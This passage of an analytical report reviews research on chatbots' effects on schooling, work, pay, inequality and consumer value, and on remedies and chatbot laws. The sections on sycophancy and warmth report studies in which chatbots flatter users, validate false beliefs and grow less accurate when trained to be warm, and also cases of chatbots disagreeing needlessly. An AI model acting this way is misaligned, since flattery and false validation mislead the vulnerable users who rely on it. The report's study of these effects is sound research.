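Chatbots can affect schoolwork by taking up a student's time, as gaming does, or by replacing practice. Limiting hours would help a student who role-plays on Character.AI until 3 a.m., but it would do little for one who has ChatGPT solve a problem set, because copying the answers may take only ten minutes.

No study like the Chinese one shows how much time spent on chatbots matters. According to Apptopia, the heaviest tenth of ChatGPT's users spend about 70 hours a month on it, less than two-thirds of the one-standard-deviation increase that Barwick and colleagues considered. Some of those hours go to study or work. Lost time is therefore a more plausible worry for companion apps and feeds than for assistants.

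Researchers have studied lost practice much more directly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with the solutions, so they could get each one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for skipping or for a wrong answer.

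| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without help: earlier AI access / none | Skipped: earlier AI access / none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weaker participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The researchers fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

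In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked it for hints and 77% for the group without AI. The groups had scored similarly before the practice, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who used it for answers may have cared less about the task.

Grace Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison, so people give up sooner. A difference in practice could explain much of the result more simply. The comparison group had just practised a dozen fraction problems, whereas many people with AI had practised very few, so they may have missed a chance to improve rather than lost any ability. They may also have been annoyed at suddenly losing a helpful tool. The researchers tested people only minutes later,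 so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day or grows over a year of daily use.

### What AI does to learning

In a wider review of research on AI in education, AI was more likely to help when students used it to understand new material than when they used it to produce their work, although neither use helped consistently. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University, who published the review in November 2026, searched 1,686 papers for strong causal evidence. Including papers from their earlier review, they had 52 such studies, 42 of them on tools for students.

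Copying from chatbots may have lowered students' test results outside the laboratory. Rismanchian and colleagues examined an American maths platform before and after the release of ChatGPT. Some practice problems were text that students could easily paste into a chatbot, while others relied on graphs that were harder to enter. After the release, students spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems. They also did worse on text problems in supervised tests, where using AI was difficult. The same students faced both types of problem, so a general decline in motivation would not explain the difference.

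In an experiment, Contractor and Reyes asked 211 American undergraduates to learn an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay about it, using either AI or ordinary sources. The students with AI knew more about the topic both immediately afterwards and a week later. Those who used AI mostly to draft the essay wrote better essays with it, but lost that advantage when they later wrote one without it.

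Students can learn less from a more supportive chatbot. Cao and colleagues gave 199 students feedback from GPT-5 on a set of tasks. Students who immediately saw the correct answer and an explanation scored higher on a later test than students whose chatbot first offered encouragement and hints, though the second group felt more encouraged and more independent. This suggests that giving answers doesn't always harm learning, perhaps because an explained answer helps someone who has already attempted the task. Walker and colleagues found several other cases in which students enjoyed working with AI more but learned no more from it.

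None of the 52 studies shows whether gains from AI last over the long term. The reviewers drew mostly on papers that had not been peer-reviewed, and more of the studies concerned college students than schoolchildren.

### When universities and schools provide the AI

Trials in real courses have produced both losses and gains. The most striking loss came in a University of Maryland study of 2,379 students, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add an AI tutor to their course websites for a term (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). Where instructors taught sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations (SD) lower with the tutor. Participation in online discussions, assignments and quizzes fell by 0.90 SD. In a conference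 version of the paper, Jing Liu and colleagues reported an only marginally significant drop of 0.29 SD in grades across all courses.

The tutor itself can hardly have caused losses this large. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement*, notes that only about 15% of the students with access used it, and about 40% of those had only one session. If the whole loss came from users, they would have lost an average of about 2.5 SD (0.37 ÷ 0.15), enough to move an average student to the bottom of the class. Bartanen considers many of the paper's main claims unsupported or wrong.

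Offering an official AI tutor may also have led students to think that using any chatbot was acceptable, or led instructors to change how they taught. Chance is another serious possibility, because the experiment randomised 30 instructors rather than 2,379 students, so a few strict graders in one group could have shifted the result. The trial is therefore weak evidence that using a tutor lowers grades, but better evidence that students may ignore one and that those who use it mostly want quick answers. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and under 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

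The most favourable result comes from *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026). Instructors built AI tools for their own courses, and scores rose by 0.32 SD (plausible range 0.06 to 0.59), measured mostly with supervised, handwritten exams on which students couldn't use AI. Gallegos found that advice on how to learn with a course assistant, rather than access alone, raised final-exam results by 0.21 SD and the chance of passing by 12 percentage points. In 18 Tennessee middle schools, *One Click Away* found a gain of 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year from Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with an AI tutor set up to coach instead of giving answers.

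These trials are a poor guide to how students use AI on their own. A study of about 26,000 Chinese students may better reflect this. Zhang (2026), in *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth*, reports that AI users scored about 20% lower in exams than non-users. But students who turn to AI for homework may already be struggling, so the gap could overstate the harm.

### Output at work and later pay

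AI can make people more productive at work even if it weakens their unaided skills. The Stanford review describes an experiment by Lu and colleagues in which university teaching assistants who received AI suggestions gave nearly twice as much feedback, and better feedback, without spending more time on it. Roy and colleagues found that teachers in England prepared lessons faster with AI, with no detectable loss of quality.

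Faster work can still do harm that the worker doesn't see. Sungu and colleagues gave secondary teachers in Türkiye a general AI tool. The teachers used it mostly to generate teaching materials, which they barely revised. Their students became less motivated, and test scores fell among students whose teachers already had below-average results. By contrast, a tool that offered tutors specific suggestions during lessons had helped the least experienced tutors most. Weaker workers may benefit from suggestions about what to do next but do worse with a tool whose output they can't judge.

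How AI use affects pay depends on whether employers reward what people produce with AI or what they can do alone. In a hypothetical case, two analysts start out equally good. One uses AI, which immediately raises her output by 20%, but she practises less and her own skill grows by 3% a year. The other works without it and improves by 5% a year. She stays ahead of him for more than nine years, and longer if the AI keeps improving. She would fall behind much sooner if she had to interview for a job without AI, or if her work were mainly catching the AI's mistakes. These growth rates are invented, because no experiment here lasted long enough to supply real ones.

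These studies also did not test whether chatbot dependence or validation lowers later earnings. Validation could lower them if, for example, a chatbot's praise persuaded someone to leave a steady job for a poor business idea. But the ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment made people more accurate on tasks with correct answers. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in working time when people took a two-week break from AI, but they did not measure pay. Researchers could test the link by randomly giving some new graduates a less flattering assistant and comparing salaries and job changes over several years, as Barwick and colleagues compared first salaries.

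## Who would gain and who would lose economically?

Consumers seem to have received most of the measurable value of chatbots so far, though half of users receive nearly all of that value. OpenAI still loses money. If AI replaced most labour, owners of capital would probably gain the most. Some writers expect self-control to determine who shares in the gains, but researchers have not tested this directly. By the best estimate, heavy phone use lowers pay too little to create a separate class of people by itself.

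### The argument about self-control

The argument is that AI makes people who direct it well more productive, but also gives everyone more absorbing distractions. Two people with the same talent and tools could then diverge economically if one uses AI to set up a business while the other spends every evening on short videos and a companion app. Friends and family could matter too, because they notice when someone is up until 3 a.m. and they pass on news of jobs.

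*AI -> inequality++*, a short undated post on near.blog, argues that AI increases inequality. It compares AI to gyms, which are open to much of the American population but make a small share of people several times stronger than average. The author thinks a few thousand people already use ChatGPT to make themselves hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars a year more productive, probably over 100 times the median user's gain. In the author's view, such people then build products like TikTok that keep others at their screens. The post gives no data for these figures. The author expects living standards at the bottom to keep rising even as the gap widens.

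The columnist David Brooks expects people who enjoy hard thinking to use AI to achieve more and many others to use it to think less. "When intelligence is plentiful, volition is valuable," he writes in a passage in Political Wire's *The People Who Will Thrive in the AI Age* (2026). The Common Reader's *Will Imagination be the Key to Thriving in the Age of AI?* quotes his warning about a "mental underclass". Psychologists call the enjoyment of hard thinking "need for cognition". Belshaw's *Need for cognition* quotes Brooks's point that this trait correlates with intelligence but is distinct from it. It also differs from self-control, since someone can love difficult problems and still be unable to stop playing online chess every evening.

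The causation could also run from money to concentration. *Thinking as a luxury good* (Blanco, 2025) summarises an essay by the British writer Mary Harrington, who thinks smartphones are turning deep thought into a privilege. If wealthy families can protect their children's attention and poor families can't, self-control would partly be a way for families to pass on advantages they already had.

The self-control argument applies if people still earn wages and those wages depend on how well they use AI. If AI could do nearly every job more cheaply than a person, self-control would be worth little in the labour market, and income would depend mainly on what people owned.

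Researchers have measured some parts of the argument and not others:

| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI raises the output of people who use it at work | Measured for many specific tasks |
| People use absorbing products more than they want to | Measured for social media in 2020, but not for chatbots |
| Heavy use lowers pay | Estimated for phone apps among Chinese graduates, but not for chatbots |
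| Self-control or social ties decide who gains from AI | Conjecture |
| The resulting gap is large compared with other inequalities | Conjecture |

### How AI could separate two equally able people

Economic theory can at least show that the argument is coherent. Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, model a junior researcher who can either do a project alone or hand it to an AI. The AI makes an unskilled researcher more likely to succeed, but only people who work alone become skilled. Resisting an immediate reward takes effort, and the cost rises steeply with the size of the reward they are passing up:

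Value of a choice = reward now + today's value of any later reward − a × (best reward on offer now − reward now)²

The number a measures how hard a person finds it to resist temptation. Suppose an unskilled researcher succeeds 40% of the time alone and 80% of the time with AI, while a skilled one always succeeds. A quick project that succeeds is worth 1 immediately. A slow one is worth 2 in today's terms but pays nothing until the next period. Each period counts 90% as much as the one before it. Ana and Ben are equally able, but a is 0.5 for Ana and 1 for Ben. The table gives the average value per period of each plan:

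| Plan | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| No AI exists, learn by working alone | 1.42 | 0.96 |
| AI exists, learn by working alone | 1.40 | 0.92 |
| AI exists, hand projects to it | 1.28 | 0.96 |

Without AI, both learn. Once AI is available, Ana still learns but Ben hands his projects to it, so he stays unskilled and keeps failing a fifth of the time. Ana ends up slightly worse off than if AI didn't exist, although she never uses it. In her first period, working alone on a slow project is worth 0.72 without AI (0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4²) and 0.48 with it (0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8²), because she now has a more tempting shortcut to resist.

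Other numbers can reverse the result. A skilled researcher can always turn out a quick paper, and someone may stay unskilled to avoid that temptation. If AI offers quick results to unskilled people too, they no longer gain anything by avoiding skill and may decide to learn after all.

Fudenberg and Levine study one person's choices, so the comparison between Ana and Ben extends their model. They also assume that a skilled person does better without AI than with it, which is now doubtful for many tasks. If AI did the work as well as a skilled person, Ben would lose little by not learning.

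### Consumers receive a lot of value, very unevenly

Economists measure consumer surplus from chatbots by finding the least money people would accept to give them up for a time. This amount already accounts for the price of a paid product, since people save that price when they give it up, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* In March 2026, Americans needed an average of $124.50 to go without chatbots for a month, up from $98 in July 2025, according to the working paper *What is Generative AI Worth?* With 115 million adult users, that comes to $172 billion a year. An earlier estimate in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) put the 2024 surplus at $97 billion, compared with about $7 billion in US generative AI revenue for OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google.

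The median in March 2026 was only $11.40. If both figures describe the same users, half of them would give up chatbots for a month for $11.40 or less. Even if everyone in that half required the full $11.40, they would account for under 5% of the total (0.5 × 11.40 ÷ 124.50). The people who value chatbots most may include both consultants who earn their living with them and people who struggle to get through an evening without a companion, but the totals don't separate these groups.

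Providers could take more of this value by raising prices if users had no alternatives. To find out whether users do have alternatives, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, examined card payments by 174 million US consumers. In April 2026, 2.9% of these consumers paid for a service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, including 2.4% who paid OpenAI and 0.5% who paid Anthropic. Nearly all of the subscribers had plans costing $30 a month or less.

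Depending on the provider, only 20% to 45% of subscribers stayed for a year, and switching increased around major model releases. Egan and colleagues then modelled how people choose between services and found that someone who values ChatGPT tends to value Claude as well, and that having one makes the other less useful. A company that raised its price would therefore lose many customers to its rivals. The researchers expect consumers to keep a large share of the surplus unless one company's models become much better than everyone else's.

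This conclusion is about general-purpose assistants and may not hold for companions. Someone who has confided in one character for a year may not accept another as a substitute, which would make it easier for the provider to raise the price. Uğuz (2026) argues in *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?* that companion companies may benefit most from their least resilient users, such as grieving or isolated people, because they form intense attachments. With flat subscriptions, companies would profit more from such users mainly if they were less likely to cancel.

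### Providers, their suppliers and the owners of capital

Investors are currently paying for part of what consumers receive. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. It spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. Some of that spending pays for developing future models, so the loss doesn't mean that OpenAI loses money on each conversation. Egan and colleagues cite estimates that consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of its revenue at the start of the year. If investors eventually insist on a profit, subscribers may face higher prices and free users more advertising.

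OpenAI's costs are income for its suppliers. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, consider computing power the industry's most significant bottleneck. Companies that sell chips or data-centre capacity can therefore make large profits even while chatbot companies undercut one another. Egan and colleagues studied consumers' willingness to switch, so their results don't rule out market power among these suppliers.

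*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) describes a possible "double harm" to workers when businesses buy AI from providers with market power. Suppose a firm pays a worker $100 for a job, and AI providers start offering to do it for $10. The worker has to take lower-paid work elsewhere but can buy the firm's products more cheaply. If one provider then dominates the market and raises its fee to $60, the firm still won't rehire the worker, because AI remains cheaper. But the firm raises its prices, so the worker's lower wage now buys less. The provider can't charge more than it would cost the firm to hire people again, and that limit falls as displaced workers' wages fall.

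In this model, the AI provider is foreign, so its profits leave the country and national income can fall even though firms have become more efficient. The United States, where several of the largest providers are based, would keep more of those profits, but only shareholders would receive them directly. The model shows when double harm could happen but does not show that it is happening now.

Owners of capital could gain most by replacing labour on a huge scale. The economist William Nordhaus wrote in a 2021 paper, which Athey and Scott Morton quote, that "capital eventually gets virtually all the cake", though he added that what little was left for workers would grow at a phenomenal rate. If workers' share of income fell from 60% to 6% while the economy grew twentyfold, they would still earn twice as much in total. Athey and Scott Morton question whether workers would benefit from this growth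 if the things that capital produces stayed expensive.

### Why compulsive use distorts the surplus

Researchers who estimate surplus assume that people benefit from anything they would have to be paid to give up. Suppose a user who gave up a companion app for a month would have cravings they would pay $30 to avoid, but would also sleep better, which is worth $20 to them. They would have to be paid $10 to give up the app, so researchers would record a surplus of $10. But if they had never started using the app, they would have the better sleep and no cravings, so the app has left them $20 a month worse off.

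Nobody has measured the size of this error for chatbots, but a 2020 experiment on social media offers a rough comparison. Allcott and colleagues attributed 31% of social media use to self-control problems and estimated that these problems cost each person $4.62 over three weeks, or about $80 a year. Subtracting $80 would hardly affect the average chatbot surplus of $1,494 a year but would remove more than half of the median user's $137. If chatbots cause a similar loss, they could be valuable overall while providing little benefit to a typical user.

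### Who is more exposed to the benefits and the harms

In *Rich more likely to use AI study finds*, Wang and colleagues analysed a Pew survey of 10,087 US adults and found that those with higher incomes or more education used AI more, were more aware of it and felt more familiar with it. Education was more closely linked to use than income was. Feeling informed about AI predicted awareness better than using it did. People can use AI without realising it, for instance when a streaming service recommends a film.

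Wang gives the example of job applicants who tailor their CVs because they know that employers screen them with AI. The survey can't show how often such knowledge leads to better jobs. People in good jobs may simply hear more about AI at work.

Poorer people may also find distraction harder to avoid. Hartford and Stein (2022), in *Attentional Harms and Digital Inequalities*, define attentional harm as losing control of one's attention in ways one wouldn't endorse on reflection. People on low incomes more often go online by phone, and Hartford and Stein argue that cheaper phones give users less control over apps and collect more personal data. Companies can use that data to choose content that keeps people online, which produces more data. Wealthier people can pay for ad-free services or for software that blocks distracting sites.

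Hartford and Stein's article is an ethical argument that draws on other people's research, and its comparison of phones is several years old. One study they cite is closer to the self-control argument. It found that people with little education and people with a lot both noticed that they were wasting time online, but highly educated people were much more likely to do something about it. They may have had more self-control, or they may have known more about the tools that could help and had more money to buy them.

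Companion chatbots may also widen social inequalities. *How AI companions could deepen social inequality* (Zhang Qiyang and two colleagues in Singapore, *Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026) gives a "rich-get-richer" account. As SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) explains it, people with strong relationships use companions to supplement them, for example by rehearsing a difficult conversation, while isolated people use companions instead of relationships and get less practice at dealing with others. Robert Kraut and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2002. Internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less support.

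The Singapore researchers based their framework on existing studies and did not run a new experiment. Some evidence fits it, since Character.AI users with fewer close relationships were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. Someone out of practice at conversation might also do badly in job interviews and earn less, but this is a further guess, because none of these studies tracked people's earnings.

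### AI has often helped weaker workers most

Most workplace experiments suggest that AI narrows the gap between stronger and weaker workers. In the best-known one, an assistant suggested replies to customer-support agents. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) reports that productivity rose by 15% overall and by about 30% among less experienced and less skilled agents. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant performed as well as agents with six months' experience who didn't. In another experiment, giving everyone AI closed about three-quarters of the productivity gap between highly educated workers and the rest.

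Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025), in *Equalizer or amplifier?*, found similar results in studies of programming and professional writing. In chess, however, stronger players benefited more from AI feedback than weaker ones. The researchers consider the evidence inconclusive and point out that technology can narrow one gap while widening another. Among white people born in the UK, computers raised the productivity of graduates relative to non-graduates, but reduced the advantage of people with high cognitive ability over others with the same education.

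AI could likewise reduce differences in skill and increase differences in self-control. A new support agent is inexperienced but may be very disciplined. Agents also work under supervision and have little chance to use a companion app, so the experiment can't show what happens when people are free to choose between learning and distraction. To test the self-control argument, researchers would have to measure participants' self-control beforehand and give them that choice.

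Bigoni and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who knew they had low ability gained the most from working with AI. Rathje and colleagues found that validating chatbots made people more inclined to rate themselves as better than average. A flattering assistant might therefore reduce the benefit for the people it could help most, by persuading them that they don't need to check their work. No experiment has tested these two effects together.

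Many of the workplace trials tested assistants that made suggestions to a person. Today's AI agents can complete many tasks on their own, and they may help novices less if employers no longer need novices to do those tasks. Leigh describes the evidence on entry-level jobs as mixed: US payroll data show possible signs of slower hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI, while studies in Denmark and Australia found little evidence that AI was the cause.

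Heavy users of AI also include many successful people. Egan and colleagues found that consumers earning over $200,000 were 1.7 times as likely to pay for AI as those earning under $50,000. Revell (2026), in *Workers using AI are seeing major benefits*, reports that regular users said they worked faster and found creative solutions, although these benefits were uneven across workers. High earners may have more uses for AI, so their greater likelihood of paying for it doesn't show that AI raised their pay. But these findings do mean that time spent with an assistant poorly predicts who will fall behind.

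### What a 2.3% loss of pay amounts to

Barwick and colleagues estimated that graduates who used phone apps about 3.6 hours a day more than average started on 2.3% lower pay. On a salary of $40,000, that is $920 a year, with a plausible range of roughly $400 to $1,600. This assumes that a result from one Chinese university holds for workers elsewhere, and it may not apply to chatbots.

AI's effect on pay is harder to pin down than its effect on output. International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a review of the evidence, finds large productivity gains for particular tasks and firms, but employees' pay rises only if employers pass on some of the gain. The table assumes that a tenth of the extra output reaches pay, and that AI adds one percentage point to the annual return on shares. Both assumptions are invented:

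| Case | Calculation | Effect per year |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy phone use | 2.3% of $40,000 | −$920 |
| Average worker with AI | a tenth of 15%, on $40,000 | +$600 |
| Novice with AI | a tenth of 30%, on $40,000 | +$1,200 |
| Median chatbot user's surplus | 12 × $11.40 | +$137 |
| Average chatbot user's surplus | 12 × $124.50 | +$1,494 |
| Owner of $10,000 in shares | 1% of $10,000 | +$100 |
| Owner of $1 million in shares | 1% of $1 million | +$10,000 |

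The loss from heavy phone use is about the same size as these possible gains from AI at work. To offset this loss, an employer would have to pass on to workers about 15% of the average worker's extra output, or 8% of a novice's. The surplus figures are not income, but they suggest that the typical user's benefit from chatbots is much smaller than $920.

Wealth makes a far bigger difference, since the two shareholders' gains differ by $9,900, more than ten times the loss from heavy phone use. If AI raises returns on capital by anything like this much, what people already own will affect their finances more than how well they control their phone use.

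The $920 estimate could understate the harm to some people. Barwick and colleagues had salaries only for graduates who had found jobs, which leaves out anyone whose phone use kept them from getting one. A loss of $920 a year would add up to $36,800 over 40 years, ignoring interest and pay rises, but the gap could equally disappear once employers can judge people by their work instead of their grades.

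### Three accounts of an underclass

In Silicon Valley, "permanent underclass" usually refers to mass unemployment. *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* (City Journal, May 2026) quotes an essay by the journalist Jasmine Sun, who says many people in the industry think there is limited time to build wealth before machines can fully replace human labour. After that, they believe, the rich would own the machines and everyone else would live on welfare. Sun notes that most economists and AI experts don't expect this. If it did happen, self-control would matter mainly because it helps people save and invest before their labour loses its value.

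A City Journal writer rejects this prediction, arguing that people's wants are unlimited, so workers who lose one job to automation will find another. The writer's concern is that governments will panic and introduce a generous basic income, which would pay people not to work and create the underclass it was meant to prevent. In a blunt version of the self-control argument, one reader commented that they had expected an article about people addicted to AI-generated entertainment, who would form an underclass "based on discipline levels".

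Displaced workers who find other jobs may earn less. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, they push down wages in the jobs they move into. Past experience may also be a poor guide, because earlier machines replaced people at a limited range of tasks, while AI may learn to do many of the new jobs too. The welfare argument has some support, since trials of small cash payments have reduced work slightly, but nobody has tried a permanent income on the scale the article describes.

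The three accounts make different predictions, so better data could help tell them apart. If self-control matters most, it should predict earnings more strongly than it did before AI among people with the same education, occupation and wealth. If job loss is the main cause, pay should fall even for disciplined workers in occupations where AI can do the work. If welfare is the main cause, people should be more likely to stop working where benefits become more generous, whether or not AI threatens their jobs.

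## What reduces the harm?

Self-imposed limits and planned breaks have the best evidence, though their effects in trials were modest. Developers can make chatbots less sycophantic, but most of the evidence comes from tests of the chatbots' answers rather than of the effects on users. California, New York and China now regulate companion chatbots, but many of their rules require measures that nobody seems to have tested on users.

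### Training chatbots to agree less

GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4o on tests of sycophancy, which suggests that developers can reduce it by changing what they reward in training. These tests measure the models' answers, so they can't show whether users think more clearly or apologise more often as a result.

The closest study to a trial on people is a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. A neutral chatbot had small social advantages over a sycophantic one but did not leave people less certain of their views. Removing sycophancy may therefore improve people's relationships more than their beliefs.

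Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle suggests that changing how a chatbot selects its examples may do more to keep users' beliefs accurate than reducing its praise. A chatbot that rarely compliments users can still give them one-sided facts, which developers could miss if they only cut back on praise.

Users are slightly less satisfied with less sycophantic chatbots. When Ibrahim and colleagues had people compare chatbots, a slim majority preferred the sycophantic one.

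### Warmer chatbots make more mistakes

Making a chatbot friendlier can undo some of this work. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026) describes an experiment in which Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner trained five language models to give warmer answers, then tested them on tasks where mistakes matter. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than those of the originals, and the problem was worst when users expressed vulnerability. The researchers also report that the warm models were 40% more likely to validate a user's false beliefs.

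For example, when asked whether coughing can prevent a heart attack, most models confirm that the idea is a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response" (Oxford Internet Institute's page on the study, 2026).

An earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) includes the instructions for rewriting ordinary answers in a warmer style for training. The rewrites had to add empathy, reassurance, an informal tone and validation of the user's feelings while keeping every factual detail the same. The models apparently learned to validate users' beliefs as well as their feelings. One possible reason is that people seldom correct someone while comforting them, so the text that models learn from rarely combines the two.

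This result is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that a neutral tone did not protect people. They changed the tone but kept the chatbot's verdict the same, whereas in the *Nature* study, training for a different tone changed the verdict. A developer who makes a product friendlier should therefore retest its accuracy, especially with users who say they are sad or frightened.

Removing the warmth would also deprive users of a benefit, since De Freitas and colleagues found that a caring companion relieved loneliness much more than a businesslike assistant did. The *Nature* study shows that one way of adding warmth reduces accuracy, but other methods might not.

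### When a chatbot disagrees too much

A developer can also overcorrect. A crude way to discourage flattery is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for any answer that praises the user. Suppose praise for a mediocre poem scores 0.2 higher than criticism, as in the earlier example, and praise for a good poem scores 0.5 higher. With beta at 0.1 and an even chance of praise to begin with, the penalty has these effects:

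| Penalty for praise | Chance of praising the mediocre poem | Chance of praising the good poem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.4 | 12% | 73% |
| 0.6 | 2% | 27% |

A penalty of 0.4 nearly stops the flattery, but it also withholds praise from good poems about a quarter of the time. At 0.6, most good poems get criticized too, so a poet learns little from criticism. A better method would reward praise only when the poem deserves it, but then someone has to judge the poem. This may be why social sycophancy is harder to train away than factual sycophancy.

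Needless disagreement from a chatbot could do real damage in personal conversations, for example by prompting a woman who has decided to leave a violent partner to consider his side.

A chatbot can also overcorrect by ending the conversation and telling the user to talk to someone they trust. This is good advice for a student with a worried sister, but a widower with no family nearby may read it as a reminder that he has nobody, and close the app without calling anyone. It is unclear how often this happens, because trials of companion chatbots mostly recruited people who were not severely isolated.

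Helping people talk to someone seems more promising than telling them to. In the experiment described earlier, people who used an AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it.

### Reminders, time limits and crisis referrals

Several laws now require break reminders, time limits or crisis referrals, but there seems to be no evidence that these change what chatbot users do. Some reminders will rarely appear. California currently requires one after three hours of continuous conversation, but the heaviest tenth of ChatGPT's users averaged 139 minutes a day in December 2025, which wouldn't trigger the reminder even in one sitting.

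Researchers have at least measured how chatbots handle crisis referrals. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots responded helpfully to just over half of the messages about suicide or self-harm. Raising that share would obviously improve the answers, but it would not show how many people then called a helpline.

Alerting a parent is a stronger measure, but it does more harm when it goes wrong. Suppose 10 of 10,000 teenagers are in imminent danger, and a detection system catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. Parents would receive about 109 alerts, of which only nine, or one in 12, would be correct. The nine correct alerts may well justify the 100 false ones. But a teenager whose parents get a false alert may stop confiding in the chatbot and still not confide in their parents.

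### What users can do themselves

In the 2020 experiment, people who could set their own limits on social media in advance used it less. No comparable trial exists for chatbots, but the same approach should work best if people set the limit the day before and make it inconvenient to lift in the evening.

Some evidence also supports planned breaks. ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely, but the researchers paid them to do it, and people who are not paid may not last the full two weeks.

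Asking a chatbot for the opposing case could plausibly reduce the harm, but this is less well tested. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, disagreeable chatbots made people less certain, but the researchers had assigned those chatbots. Someone who asks for objections can dismiss them as something they requested.

In the number puzzle, random examples helped players more than contradiction did. This suggests that a user who suspects a colleague of stealing ideas might learn more by asking a chatbot how often two people in the same office come up with similar ideas than by asking it to defend the colleague.

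Users can also hide which answer they want, for example by presenting their own business plan as somebody else's. After a quarrel, they could describe both people in the third person and ask who was at fault. This should make the chatbot less likely to simply agree with them, but it would still have only one person's account of the quarrel.

### What the rules cover

The table shows the main rules as of 5 December 2026 and the part of the worry that each one addresses:

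| Rule | Status | Who it covers | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 companion law | In force since November 2025 | All users | Crises, and mistaking a chatbot for a person |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | All users, with extra duties for known minors | Crises and long sessions |
| China's rules on human-like AI | In force since July 2026 | All users, with extra rules for minors and older people | Validation, displacement and compulsive use |
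| New York's 2026 chatbot law | Signed, starts January 2027 | Under-18s | Validation and displacement |
| California's Adam's Law | Signed, main duties start July 2027 | Under-18s | Validation, displacement and compulsive use |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force, with cases against TikTok and Meta | Users of large platforms | Compulsive use of feeds |
| California's law on addictive social media | Signed in September 2026 | Under-16s | Compulsive use of feeds |

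None of these rules deals with the last link in the chain, lost earnings and who collects the economic gains.

### California and New York: the laws in force

The two American laws already in force mostly address emergencies. California's SB 243 (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) bars a company from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and referring users to crisis services. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take steps against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

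From July 2027, companies will have to report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. These counts will show how often companies refer users, but not whether the referrals help. A rising number could mean better detection, more users or more people in distress.

The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) imposes a similar duty to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. Its *Notifications* (2025) requires a notice that users are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation (at most once a day) and every three hours after that. These notices probably won't make people discount a chatbot's advice, since AI labels did not do so in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, but they may help someone who is beginning to think a character is real.

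### California's Adam's Law

California's next law goes much further. By default, it limits children to one hour of continuous conversation and two hours a day, with push notifications and memory of earlier conversations turned off (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings.

Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing certain things with a child, including:

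- using excessive praise or flattery
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- expressing romantic interest
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to come back often
- claiming a special understanding of the child.

The ban on flattery may not cover one-sided facts, which seem to change people's views more than praise does. For example, a chatbot could give a 15-year-old four accurate arguments for dropping a friend, and none against, without clearly flattering the teenager.

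The time limits apply to each company separately, so a child can spend two hours with one chatbot and then two more with another. If the law treats ChatGPT as a companion, a teenager who uses up the two hours revising chemistry in the afternoon could be unable to chat with it that evening when they are upset.

California's chatbot legislation lets companies choose how to respond to a credible and imminent threat of self-harm by a child. They can notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. They must notify a parent, where practicable, if they know that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations. The news article *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) overstated the duty when it reported that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of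 self-harm.

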